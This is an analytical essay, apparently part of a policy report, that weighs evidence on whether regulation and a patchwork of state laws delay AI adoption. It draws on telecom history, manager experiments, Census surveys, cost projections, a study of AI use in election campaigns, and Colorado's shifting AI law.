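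Once mobile phones were on sale, 23 states regulated the price of mobile service in some way. In 1993 Congress barred states from regulating mobile companies' rates or market entry, effective August 1994. Seven states asked the FCC to let them continue, and it refused them all. No federal price control replaced the state rules, and states kept their authority over other terms of service.

Hazlett (2003), in *Is Federal Preemption Efficient in Cellular Phone Regulation*, treats the change as a natural experiment and argues for federal control. A former FCC chief economist, he was advising a consultancy that had worked for Verizon Wireless. His figures come mostly from the industry's trade association.

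| | 1991 | 1993 | 1995 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per minute | $0.51 | $0.57 | $0.51 | $0.12 |
| Minutes used (billions) | 11.2 | 19.2 | 37.8 | 619 |
| Subscribers (millions) | 7.6 | 16.0 | 33.8 | 140.8 |
| Minutes per subscriber per month | 123 | 100 | 93 | 366 |

Revenue per minute fell by about 11 percent between 1993 and 1995, after rising by about 12 percent in the two years before. States such as New York had warned that companies would raise prices once regulators could no longer threaten them, but they were wrong, at least about the national average.

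It is harder to show that the federal law caused the fall. Mobile customers paid a fixed monthly charge, so revenue per minute rose when they talked less, and the average customer talked less in 1993 than in 1991. Revenue per subscriber fell both before and after the law, from about $63 a month in 1991 to $57 in 1993 and $47 in 1995. The number of subscribers grew by about 111 percent in each two-year period. More than half the states had never regulated mobile rates, so the law did not change prices there, and a national average mixes those states with the others.

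Comparisons between states are more useful. William Shew studied 95 local markets in 1985, 1988 and 1991 and found higher prices where states regulated, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of his three comparisons. Tomaso Duso found a similar pattern in 122 markets between 1984 and 1988. Neither study found that state price control helped customers, though states may have chosen to regulate because their prices were high. California's regulators told the FCC that the state's rates were among the highest in the country and had not fallen with companies' costs. Companies there needed permission to change their prices, which gave any company that expected trouble raising a price later a reason not to cut it. Hazlett suggests that this requirement helped keep rates high.

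The large fall in prices came after 1995, and by then much more than the law on state rates had changed. The FCC had created six new licences and began auctioning them in 1995, and the first new competitors opened in late 1995 or early 1996. Nextel built a national network from licences meant for taxi dispatchers and pizza deliveries. Hundreds of mergers joined local networks. The largest operator covered a quarter of the population in 1992, and by 2002 each of the six largest covered more than 70 percent. This growth suggests heavy investment, although companies gained some of the coverage by buying existing networks. In 1998 AT&T introduced a plan with one price for the whole country, and its rivals soon copied it.

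Hazlett credits much of the fall to national networks and argues that differing state rules on contracts and advertising would break them up again. However, these mergers overcame fragmentation created by a single national regulator rather than by state law. The FCC had divided the country into 734 licence areas.

None of this evidence separates the effect of uniform rules from the effect of fewer rules. The 1993 law removed the states' differing price controls without replacing them, so mobile pricing became uniform and unregulated at the same time. Researchers could have isolated the effect of uniformity only if Congress had replaced the state controls with a similarly strict federal one. A federal AI law that imposed its own duties would therefore be a different kind of change from the one Hazlett studied.

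### Network sharing and a decade of argument

A later dispute in the industry was more directly about investment. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the local phone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors, and the FCC set the method for pricing the leases. The companies sued, a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's rules, and in February 2005 the agency began to phase out the most demanding version of the leasing requirement.

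Hausman objected in 1997 that such leases discourage new investment. In a chapter of *Telecommunications Regulation* written ten years after that objection, Hausman and Sidak (2014) offer two examples. In 2003 the FCC exempted new network investment from the sharing rules, and soon afterwards the two largest American phone companies began laying optical fibre to homes. Telstra, the main phone company in Australia, refused to build a similar network until regulators guaranteed how they would treat it. Telstra's refusal fits the theory of waiting, though it could also have been a bargaining tactic. The American companies had another reason to build, because cable companies were starting to sell telephone service over their own networks.

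Rosston had defended the FCC's approach in his 1997 comments. Its order told states to allow for sunk costs and falling equipment prices when setting lease charges, so in his view a properly calculated charge would compensate companies for the risk of investing. In a 2005 article in a magazine published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Jerry Ellig of George Mason University called the debate over the phone companies' own investment inconclusive. One difficulty is that state regulators were unlikely to let a phone company's service get much worse, so lower lease income might have led to higher charges elsewhere instead of less investment.

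The evidence on competitors was clearer. Ellig reports that the rules encouraged competitors to lease the old phone companies' networks and discouraged them from building their own, although regulators had hoped leasing would lead to building. Hausman and Sidak accept that sharing may have increased competition, as measured by competitors' market share. Robert Crandall estimated that all the sharing rules together saved households and small businesses about $1.3 billion a year. Ellig compares this with the $3.1 billion a year that just one of those rules moved from the old phone companies to their competitors.

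Ellig also estimates that uncertainty about the FCC's rules cost consumers $4.5 billion in 2003. Until 2005, nobody knew whether the FCC would extend the sharing rules to broadband internet service. He adds that later federal decisions removed this uncertainty.

### Launching without permission

Phone companies needed a regulator's approval before they could sell a new service, and their competitors could use the proceedings to delay it. Most companies can launch an AI system without approval. Even under California's rule on companion chatbots, the operator does its own risk assessment and doesn't have to wait for competitors' objections. Prieger's results on approval times are therefore most relevant to AI products that need a licence or a regulator's clearance, such as medical devices. His finding that companies created fewer services under strict regulation could apply more widely, because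 the cost of complying with a rule can deter a firm even when its product doesn't need approval.

The phone companies also controlled local networks that competitors could not easily copy, and regulators set many of their prices. The FCC's fear of hidden subsidies made sense for such companies but makes little sense for a startup with no captive customers. The same monopoly increased the loss from the delays, because no other supplier offered voice messaging to households when the Bell companies could not. If one developer holds back a chatbot from one state, residents can usually find another, and Hausman's method would count only the difference in value between the two as a loss. The loss would be much greater if a rule kept a whole type of product off the market, as the FCC did with mobile phones.

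Hausman, Prieger and Hazlett all measure what customers lose or gain in prices and services. They don't estimate the injuries a delay might have prevented, but this hardly matters for voice mail. Lavey, writing about regulatory hurdles to new telephone services, calls the potential harm from such services "minuscule". The potential harm from a chatbot that gives medical advice to teenagers may not be as small.

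Economists can estimate the monetary value of safety improvements in telecommunications. Ellig describes a study of Enhanced 911, a system that shows emergency operators where a caller is. Among heart patients, the system reduced the risk of death within six hours of the call by 60 percent. Valuing each life at $450,000, the researchers estimated benefits of $684,000 a year for a typical county, and hospitals there saved another $304,000. The system cost about $800,000 a year, and heart cases made up less than a tenth of emergency calls. To judge whether delaying a risky AI product was worthwhile, an economist would need to compare a similar estimate of the harm avoided with the kind of loss that Hausman calculated.

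## What managers say and how they answer in experiments

Economists studying power stations and telephone services had decades of records. Most state AI laws are too new for that, so some researchers have asked managers how they would respond to regulation, and others have projected the cost of complying with a law. This evidence is at least about AI, but it consists of stated plans and forecasts rather than records of delayed launches or purchases.

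### An experiment with 1,245 managers

Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, tested whether reading about regulation changes managers' plans for AI. They recruited American managers through SurveyMonkey in August 2019, three years before ChatGPT. They dropped people who were not managers, worked for businesses with fewer than 50 employees, rushed through the questions or admitted not paying full attention. That left 1,245 of the 2,610 responses, from managers in health care, retail and wholesale, and transport.

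Every manager read that early adopters of AI had begun to profit from it. A control group then read a paragraph on AI strategy that mentioned bias, safety and privacy but no laws. The others read about one of four kinds of regulation:

- The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress that would have made companies disclose how their AI systems worked and what effects they had.
- The approach of the federal agency that oversees the manager's own industry.
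- Existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights, which already covers companies that use AI.
- California's privacy law, which was due to take effect in 2020.

The managers then said how many business processes they would adopt AI in during the following year, from 0 to "10 or more". The average answer was 3.4. The table shows how each text changed the answer compared with the control group.

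| Managers read about | Change in planned processes | Share of the average | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general AI bill | −0.55 | −16 percent | −1.06 to −0.04 |
| Their industry's agency | −0.39 | −11 percent | −0.87 to +0.10 |
| Existing law | −0.62 | −18 percent | −1.10 to −0.14 |
| California's privacy law | −0.44 | −13 percent | −0.83 to −0.06 |

Reminding managers of laws they already had to obey reduced their plans to use AI at least as much as describing a new bill did. The law had not changed for those managers, so the drop must have come from thinking about lawsuits and liability just before answering. Part of the response to the bill probably has the same cause, and that part might fade once managers go back to work.

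Lee and colleagues suggest that clearer rules could increase adoption, since a new general law seems to deter managers no more than existing law does. The experiment did not test this, because no group read about a law that resolved the uncertainties in existing law. Lee and colleagues also conclude that rules for a single industry deter managers less than a general law, but the two estimates differ by only 0.17 of a process, far less than the margin of error on either. The text for transport managers also described an agency trying to remove barriers to self-driving vehicles, so those managers were partly reading about deregulation.

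The reductions were concentrated in firms with revenue below $10 million, which made up about half the sample. The bill in Congress would have applied to companies with yearly receipts of at least $50 million, or with personal information on more than a million consumers. Most of the small firms would have been exempt, so their managers apparently reacted to the idea of regulation rather than its terms. Retail managers cut their plans by 23 to 28 percent whichever text they read. Transport managers showed no clear change, though each group had only about 46.

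The managers also divided an imaginary AI budget among six uses. None was specifically for ethics or legal work. The closest was developing an AI strategy that fitted the company's business, which received about 15 percent of the budget on average. Reading about the general bill raised that share by 3 percentage points, mostly by reducing the shares for training employees and buying AI software. The published version of the study, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), describes the category as "AI strategy including ethical issues". All four texts made managers rate AI safety as more important. The size of the budget did not clearly change, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large rise or fall.

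The experiment provides little evidence about a patchwork of state laws, because no group read about states with conflicting rules. The text on California's law added that other states would probably pass similar ones, but its effect was no larger than that of the other texts. The researchers also gave most of the new rules a start date of 2020 so that managers would not make different guesses about timing. This suited their purpose but removed much of the uncertainty that gives firms a reason to wait. To measure the effect of fragmentation, a researcher would have to describe one national law to some managers, and describe to others the same duties divided among differently worded state laws.

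The results may not carry over to generative AI. The 2019 questions concerned machine learning, image recognition and language processing, which companies often had to fit into their operations at some expense. Many firms now start with a monthly subscription, which they can cancel if the law changes. The sample was also unusual. About three-quarters of the managers said their businesses already used each of the three technologies, while official figures put AI use at about 3 percent of American firms in 2016–2018. The managers' firms were larger than average, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. Some managers probably defined AI more loosely than government statisticians do.

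### Why firms do without AI

The main official source on American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 percent of firms were using AI and 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it within six months, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

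In the winter of 2023–24, the bureau also asked firms that did not expect to use AI in the next six months why not, and let them choose several reasons. The table gives most of the answers, first as a share of firms and then weighted by each firm's number of employees.

| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share of firms | Weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|
| AI is not applicable to the business | 80.9 percent | 76.2 percent |
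| Lack of knowledge of what AI can do | 7.3 percent | 8.8 percent |
| Concerns about privacy or security | 6.6 percent | 8.9 percent |
| The technology is not mature enough | 6.1 percent | 8.1 percent |
| Too expensive | 4.1 percent | 4.6 percent |
| Lack of skilled workers | 2.9 percent | 3.6 percent |
| Lack of the necessary data | 2.2 percent | 2.4 percent |
| Laws and regulations prevent or restrict use | 1.2 percent | 2.5 percent |

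Regulation ranked tenth of eleven possible reasons for not expecting to use AI, above only disappointment with earlier use. The percentage of firms that cited it is low partly because so many, such as nail salons and dry cleaners, saw no use for AI at all. It is more useful to compare the firms that cited regulation with those that were likely to adopt AI. About 71 percent of all firms expected not to use AI, so those that cited regulation were a little under 1 percent of all firms, while 6.5 percent expected to use AI. If every firm that cited regulation would have adopted AI without it, the share expecting to use AI would have been about 7.4 percent. Regulation could therefore have noticeably reduced planned adoption, but this estimate is an upper limit because some of these firms had other reasons too.

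The survey has several gaps as a measure of delay. The bureau asked for reasons only from firms that had ruled out AI for the next six months. A firm waiting for its legislature to vote would more naturally have answered that it did not know, and 22.9 percent of firms gave that answer. The wording about laws that "prevent or restrict" AI fits a rule in force better than doubt about a future one. Firms also answered before Colorado passed the first broad state AI law.

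The bureau repeated the questions between November 2025 and February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10 percent of those contacted. In North Carolina, the most common reason for not planning to use AI was still that it did not apply to the business, followed by lack of knowledge, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. The leading reasons had not changed after two years of new state laws, at least in that state. Nationally, 56.2 percent of firms had no plans to use AI and 22.2 percent were unsure, but the unsure firms still had no opportunity to explain why.

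Statistics Canada asked businesses more generally what limited their use of AI. In its *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), based on 9,251 responses from April and May 2026, the two most common barriers were cybersecurity or privacy (13.4 percent) and cost (10.6 percent), so no more than about one business in ten can have named regulation. Regulation was a more common concern in information and cultural industries (21.9 percent) and in health care (17.6 percent).

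Information and cultural businesses also used AI more than any other industry, at 42.3 percent. They were also the most likely to name privacy, cost and a shortage of skilled workers as barriers. A firm that has tried to use AI knows more about what gets in the way than a farm that has never considered it. Complaints about regulation may therefore be most common where adoption is fastest, so a high number of complaints doesn't show that firms have avoided AI. Regulation might still have limited or slowed their use of it.

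Question wording can greatly change the answers. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites research in which American firms report 7 percent AI use when asked about producing goods or services and 17 percent when asked about any business function. Wording matters even more for regulation. If a reminder of ordinary negligence law can cut managers' plans by 18 percent, a trade association that opens its questionnaire by describing conflicting state laws should expect to hear that firms are holding back, though its members might answer sincerely. Readers need to know who paid for such a survey, how it recruited respondents and whether they could choose a barrier other than regulation before giving it much weight.

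### Where 40,000 lost jobs came from

Estimates of a law's cost have a different weakness, since most of the result can depend on a number nobody has measured. In August 2025 the Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank that studies Colorado's economy, estimated the effects of the state's original AI law, which the legislature later replaced before it took effect. The law would have required companies to manage the risk of discrimination, assess their systems every year and tell people when AI helped make an important decision about them.

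The institute projected a loss of roughly 40,000 jobs in 2030. It assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1 percent in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services, then used a commercial model of the regional economy to calculate the effects on prices, investment and employment. The institute chose 1 percent, rather than deriving a figure from the law's requirements, because data were limited and it wanted to show that even a small increase in costs would have large effects.

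The institute acknowledged that the law would leave most job tasks unaffected, but its 1 percent figure is less cautious than it sounds, because production costs include rent, wages, medical supplies and everything else an industry buys. The institute also made a narrower estimate of what all employers would spend to comply when they used AI in personnel decisions. Assuming that spending on personnel technology would rise by 10 percent, it put that cost at up to $99.4 million a year, which led to 1,480 fewer jobs in 2030 in the same model. If the model responds roughly in proportion, a loss of 40,000 jobs implies extra costs of about $2.7 billion a year, some 27 times as much. Banks and hospitals would have had duties beyond personnel decisions, so their costs should have been higher than the narrower estimate, but the institute gave no evidence that those duties would cost billions.

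A second calculation concerned the companies that develop AI. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) measured a fall in investment in European startups, relative to American ones, after the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect. The institute used two of their results, a 17 percent fall in weekly investment and a 39.6 percent fall in the average amount raised per deal. It then applied the 39.6 percent figure to something much larger than startup investment.

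| Assumption | Jobs missing in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Growth in Colorado's venture capital is 17 percent lower | 328 |
| Growth in Colorado's venture capital is 39.6 percent lower | 764 |
| The whole technology sector adds 40 percent less to economic growth | 30,359 |

The last step multiplied the estimate by 40. The institute estimated that venture capital, the money investors put into young companies, equals about $10,000 for every $1 million of Colorado's output. The technology sector produces about a fifth of the state's output, and most of it is established businesses that do not depend on the next funding round. Jia and her colleagues' result gives no reason to think that these businesses' growth would fall by the same percentage. The comparison is also a poor guide to fragmentation, because the European law was a single set of rules for the whole EU.

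Other estimates are built the same way. The Common Sense Institute describes a study by the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, that put the cost of AI regulation to Florida at $38 billion by assuming a 1 percent loss of productivity. In support, the Common Sense Institute cites forecasts that AI will raise productivity by 0.1 to 1.5 percent. A 1 percent loss would therefore cancel the whole gain in the lower forecasts and two-thirds of it in the highest. No state law on disclosure or hiring software would plausibly do that, since so many uses of AI fall outside such laws.

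These models can still help estimate how a known cost would spread through an economy. The personnel estimate comes closest to this because it starts from a task that the law required. But an extra cost need not cause a delay, and a company may cancel a project over a requirement that would have cost almost nothing. The institute suggested that hospitals worried about liability might postpone AI tools, but its model could not estimate how many would do so or for how long. The model also mostly left out effects on consumers, such as any discrimination the law might have prevented. Because the law never took effect, nobody can compare the projections with what happened.

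### Whether firms do what they plan

*AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) uses the Census survey to compare the share of firms that expected to use AI within six months with the share that reported using it six months later. At first, firms adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and lately at about the expected rate. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25 percent, but it grew by 14 percent, according to TechInformed, a trade publication. At the end of 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI, and just over 21 percent were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

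The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that firms' predictions of their AI use were on average within 2 percentage points of actual use, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. Two percentage points is a large error when fewer than 10 percent of firms use AI, as in 2023. The average can also be accurate when many individual firms are wrong, because firms that adopt AI unexpectedly can offset firms that abandon plans to adopt it.

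The early forecasts were off by about as much as the whole effect that Lee and colleagues found. Random assignment protects their experiment from ordinary optimism, because managers in every group should overestimate their plans to a similar degree. But the experiment does not show that a manager who gave a lower number after reading about a law would have bought less AI a year later. Lee and colleagues warn in Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* that they measured intentions, not behaviour.

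A manager may not control the decision either. In the latest Census questions, 22.6 percent of American firms said their employees had used AI for work in the past six months, while 17.9 percent said the business itself had used it in the past two weeks. The periods differ, but part of the gap probably comes from workers who use a chatbot before their employer has decided whether to adopt AI. A rule that makes a company postpone its official system might therefore have less effect on its staff, who might use tools that nobody at the company has checked.

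Researchers can compare stated plans with later actions if respondents consent. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), an experiment on German tax advisers, gave some of them information about automation and then linked their answers to the job vacancies they posted. Nearly all the advisers consented to this. The information did not change their stated plans to hire or dismiss staff, and it had no detectable effect on the vacancies they posted between April and August 2025.

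## AI use measured under different rules

The most direct test of whether AI rules slow the use of AI compares records of use in places with and without a rule. Such tests appear to be very rare for American state laws. One from November 2026 covers election campaigns, which adopt AI even though they are not businesses.

### Election campaigns under state AI laws

Between 2019 and 2025, 26 states passed laws that ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections or require a label on it. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, tested whether campaigns covered by these laws used less AI. They listed 12,977 candidates for Congress, state legislatures, governor, attorney general and mayor from 2023 to 2025, and collected about 30,000 texts and 105,000 images from campaign websites, X posts and emails.

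Pangram, a commercial program, estimated how much AI had contributed to each text, and an OpenAI model classified each image as AI-generated or not. They flagged 7.6 percent of the texts and 6.1 percent of the images. The image figure is unreliable because, in a trial on 340 images that an earlier study had labelled, half of them AI-generated, the model wrongly flagged about one in ten of the real ones. False positives at that rate could account for every image it flagged in the campaigns. These errors probably have little to do with state law, so they are more likely to add noise to a comparison between states than to bias it.

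The researchers combined the results into a score for each campaign, from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (only AI content). In 2024 the average score was between 0.05 and 0.07 for every type of office. To separate the effect of the laws from other differences between states, they used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in scores in 14 states where a law took effect during the period with changes elsewhere in the same years. They also adjusted for party, funding, whether the candidate already held the office, and the district's political leaning where that data was available.

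| Candidates | Number | Difference in score under a law | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All offices | 7,175 | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | 817 | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | 6,205 | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Mayors | 144 | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

Across all offices, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Only federal candidates used measurably less AI under a state law. Gueorguieva and colleagues warn that these differences are descriptive and do not show that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

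The overall result is weaker evidence of no effect than it first appears, because the average score is about 0.06 and the interval runs from a fall that would eliminate nearly all AI content to a rise of more than a third. The researchers call the federal difference modest, but its size, 0.035, is more than half the average score for House candidates in 2024. The difference may be due to chance, since a test of three levels of office would turn up at least one apparent effect about one time in seven even if the laws had no effect at any level. The estimate also depends on how the researchers determine which candidates had to comply. When they used a different record, the federal difference grew to −0.063.

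Their other statistical model, which adjusts more loosely for differences between states, gives the opposite result. Candidates under a disclosure law had scores about 6 percent higher than candidates under no law, and candidates under a ban had scores about 15 percent higher. Only Texas and Minnesota have bans, and neither changed its status during the period, so the 15 percent figure mostly reflects how campaigns in those two states differ from campaigns elsewhere. Holding office mattered more than either type of law, with incumbents' scores 20 percent lower than challengers'.

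The laws also cover only a small part of what the researchers measured. Nearly all concern "materially deceptive" content, and most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. A candidate who has a chatbot draft a page on health policy breaks none of them. The study left out video, where a convincing fake of an opponent is most likely to appear. It therefore tests whether the laws made campaigns wary of AI in general, but cannot show whether they reduced deepfakes.

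Few campaigns labelled their AI content. The researchers found one website that mentioned it, and no label on any of 505 X posts with images that the software had flagged. Most of this content was probably lawful without a label, so the lack of labels does not prove that campaigns broke the law. Spending records also show the limits of detection. Of 129 candidates who reported paying for AI tools, 48 percent had no flagged content, partly because many of the tools handle phone calls or take notes.

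The theory of investment under uncertainty gives no reason to expect political campaigns to delay much, because they can start using a chatbot for almost nothing and cannot put off the election until the rules are clearer. Even a precise finding of no effect on campaigns would therefore be weak evidence about hospitals or banks.

### Businesses and start-ups

Studies that link state AI laws to business adoption, job advertisements, new companies or venture funding are hard to find, if any exist. Critics of the patchwork of state laws often rely on calculations instead. The Fortune opinion article *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites an analysis by Harvard Kennedy School researchers in which tripling a start-up's fixed compliance costs turns an operating margin of 13 percent into a loss of 7 percent. If revenue and other costs stay the same,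 that 20-point drop means the start-up was already spending 10 percent of its revenue on compliance and would now spend 30 percent. The calculation does not show that any state law triples compliance costs or that start-ups typically spend that much.

Comparing states' overall use of AI is misleading because their populations differ. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) measures use of Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, by state. California accounts for 25.3 percent of American use, New York for 9.3 percent and Texas for 6.7 percent. The District of Columbia ranks first when use is adjusted for population, with 3.82 times its share of the working-age population, followed by Utah, California, New York and Virginia.

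In September 2025, S&P Global Market Intelligence named Colorado, California, New York and Texas as the states that had passed the most laws aimed directly at AI. Two of the four are also among the top five states for Claude use per person. Taken at face value, this would mean that regulation speeds up AI use, or at least doesn't slow it.

California shows why comparing AI use across states doesn't isolate the effect of their laws. It has many of the companies that build AI and the engineers who try it first, so its use would be high under almost any law. That concentration also gives its legislators more reason to regulate, so high use may lead to laws, whatever effect the laws then have on use. Leaving California out would solve only part of the problem, because its rules also affect other states when companies follow them nationwide.

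Income differences can also hide the effect of state laws. Across states, 1 percent higher output per person goes with 1.8 percent higher Claude use, so a state 10 percent richer than another would be expected to use Claude about 19 percent more. If the richer state's laws cut use by 15 percent, the two states would have almost the same level of use. A researcher could adjust for income, but it explains less than half of the variation between states, so other differences could also matter a great deal.

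The Claude figures also cover only one company's free and lower-priced subscription accounts, held mostly by individuals choosing a tool for themselves. But state rules on hiring or lending software apply to the employer or bank.

### Comparisons across borders

Comparisons between Europe and the United States have the same weakness on a larger scale. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) notes that Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, which critics often blame on strict rules. European start-ups also have less venture capital and face legal systems that differ between countries. Most start-ups everywhere fail for reasons such as weak demand or lack of money. Researchers mostly see the ones that survived, which makes the effect of regulation even harder to isolate.

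Much of the better evidence concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, rather than the AI Act. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen describe research covering 61 countries in which companies heavily exposed to European markets lost an average of 8 percent of profits and 2 percent of sales after the GDPR took effect. Small technology firms lost more, while large providers of computing services had no significant decline. Other studies found that some companies shifted from radically new products to smaller improvements, and that demand grew for privacy tools. Lower profits may lead a company to launch fewer products, but they do not measure launch delays.

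Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen consider the evidence against regulatory uncertainty stronger than the evidence against regulation itself. In one of their examples, companies that introduced the first medical device of a new type spent about a third longer in the American approval process than companies that followed them, and the delays shrank when regulators published objective guidance. New types of device may take longer partly because they are harder to evaluate, but that would not explain why guidance helped.

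Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in spring 2023 may be a clearer test, because one country suddenly lost the service while its neighbours kept it. Italy's data-protection authority imposed the block under the GDPR, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. Any effect it had on work in Italy is therefore evidence about a sudden ban under privacy law.

Dates can also help separate the possible causes of late European launches. The AI Act's first duties applied from February 2025, so the Act could have delayed an earlier launch only if the company was preparing for rules that did not yet apply. For the largest platforms, a third possible cause is the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that limits how they can favour their own services. A company's own explanation is useful but not decisive, because a company lobbying against a law has a reason to blame it.

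The research for this section did not get to studies of the Italian block, records of which AI products arrived late in the EU, or the Census Bureau's adoption rates by state. Their absence here does not mean that the evidence is missing or that it shows no delay.

### Colorado's law, on and off

Colorado's attempt to regulate automated decisions shows the uncertainty companies face when planning. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI law in May 2024, after publicly asking legislators to revisit it. The law was due to take effect in February 2026 and would have required companies to manage the risk of discrimination and assess any AI they used for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing.

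Legislators could not agree on how to amend the law, so they changed only its start date, to June 30, 2026. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have enforced it, shared the governor's doubts. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a bulletin from the law firm Jenner & Block, both had said that a "state-by-state patchwork" made it harder to build a strong technology sector.

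On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, asked a federal court to block Colorado's AI law as unconstitutional. The Justice Department joined the case. The law firm Proskauer's bulletin *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* says this was apparently the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since President Trump's executive order. The firm told employers to prepare for the law to take effect on June 30, and to follow the lawsuit in case they no longer had to comply.

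Weiser then joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines in the case, and four days later Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung halted enforcement. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the order protected companies from penalties and investigation for anything they did up to 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request to block the law.

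The ruling soon mattered much less because on May 14 Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), the new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programme and the impact assessments. A company must instead notify people before it uses a covered system and explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days. It must also let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask a human to reconsider.

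The table shows what an employer already using hiring software could sensibly have done at each stage.

| Date | State of the law | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Due in February 2026; the governor wants changes | Keep using the software and list the decisions it affects |
| September 2025 | Due on June 30, 2026 | Put off the impact assessment |
| Early April 2026 | Three months away, with no agreed amendment | Start the assessment |
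| Late April 2026 | A court order suspends enforcement | Pause, but keep the drafts |
| Mid-May 2026 | A narrower law is due in January 2027 | Drop the steps that only the old law required |
| October 2026 | Draft rules are out and final ones are due by the end of the year | Prepare notices and train human reviewers |

The employer never had to stop using the software, and the duties in the 2024 law never took effect. Uncertainty gave the employer a reason to postpone the compliance work, much as it led coal-plant owners in Texas to postpone buying scrubbers. If the impact assessment took three months, an employer that worked back from each deadline would have started at the end of March 2026 and been about six weeks in when Polis signed the replacement. An employer that started in the summer of 2024 would have finished long before then, and perhaps updated the assessment more than once.

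Some of the early work remained useful. Employers can still face discrimination claims whatever the AI law requires, and California's civil-rights regulations expressly treat bias tests as relevant evidence. An employer that had tested its software would be in a better position in such a case. The purely administrative parts of the assessment were wasted.

An employer that had not yet bought custom hiring software had a harder choice. In May 2024 it could expect the legislature to settle the law during the 2025 session, so waiting a year might have been worthwhile. When that session ended without an agreement, the employer had the same reason to wait a little longer. Settling the law took two years in all, and in the theory section's example a wait of that length is just long enough to make investing at once the better choice. The employer could not have known this in advance, and a series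 of short waits can delay a firm's adoption of software for longer than it would have accepted at the start.

The Colorado Attorney General's Office must adopt rules to clarify the replacement law before it takes effect. In late October, Crenshaw (2026) complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the final rules would arrive only shortly before the start date. The office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that this promise does not bind the office, and asked that companies get at least twelve months after the final rules before they have to comply.

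The new law also gives companies 60 days to correct a violation before they face a civil penalty, which could make it less risky to wait for clearer rules before complying. But the attorney general can refuse the 60 days to a company that knowingly breaks the law, and an employer that deliberately waits may be doing that. Crenshaw asked the attorney general's office to define a knowing violation as a systemic or uncorrected failure, which would make waiting safer.

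The law's history makes it likely that Colorado employers postponed compliance work and possible that they postponed using AI, at least for costly custom systems. Measuring any delay the law caused in AI adoption would require adoption figures for Colorado and similar states before and after each date, which the research for this section also did not cover.

### Why an effect would be hard to measure

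Colorado's 2024 law never took effect, so a researcher measuring a delay there would have no period under the law to study. The design that Gueorguieva and colleagues used needs places where a rule took effect during the study period. They had 14 such states for election laws and still got wide margins of error. Far fewer states would qualify for a study of broad rules on automated decisions. Any effect of the Colorado law must have come from companies' expectations, which may have changed at the signing, the postponement, the lawsuit or the repeal. A researcher would have to decide which of those dates counts as the start.

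Weak enforcement also makes it hard to measure how a law affects AI use. Few employers in New York City have complied with its law on hiring software, and a rule that companies ignore won't change how they use AI. Finding no change could therefore mean that the rule doesn't harm business or that companies haven't yet felt its effects. Colorado has promised to focus on intentional violations, which may make the first year of its law hard to interpret for the same reason.

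Some companies also operate in more than one of the jurisdictions that researchers want to compare. The new Colorado law covers anyone a business evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado, including applicants who live elsewhere. A company based in Texas that hires for its Denver office must therefore follow the law for those jobs, but a survey that sorts firms by headquarters would count it as unregulated.

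Data on large companies often cannot be divided by state. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, measured adoption from the annual reports of 510 of America's largest listed companies. An AI model rated each report on a five-point scale, from no mention of current use to AI as a core part of the business. Each rating covers the whole company, so it cannot show whether a national retailer uses AI differently in Colorado than in other states. By 2025, 21 percent of the companies were in the top two categories, up from 5 percent in 2022.

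The same study shows how much the mix of industries matters. In 2025, 62 percent of technology companies were in the top two categories, where they made up two-thirds of all firms. A state with many software firms would appear ahead of a farming state under any set of rules.

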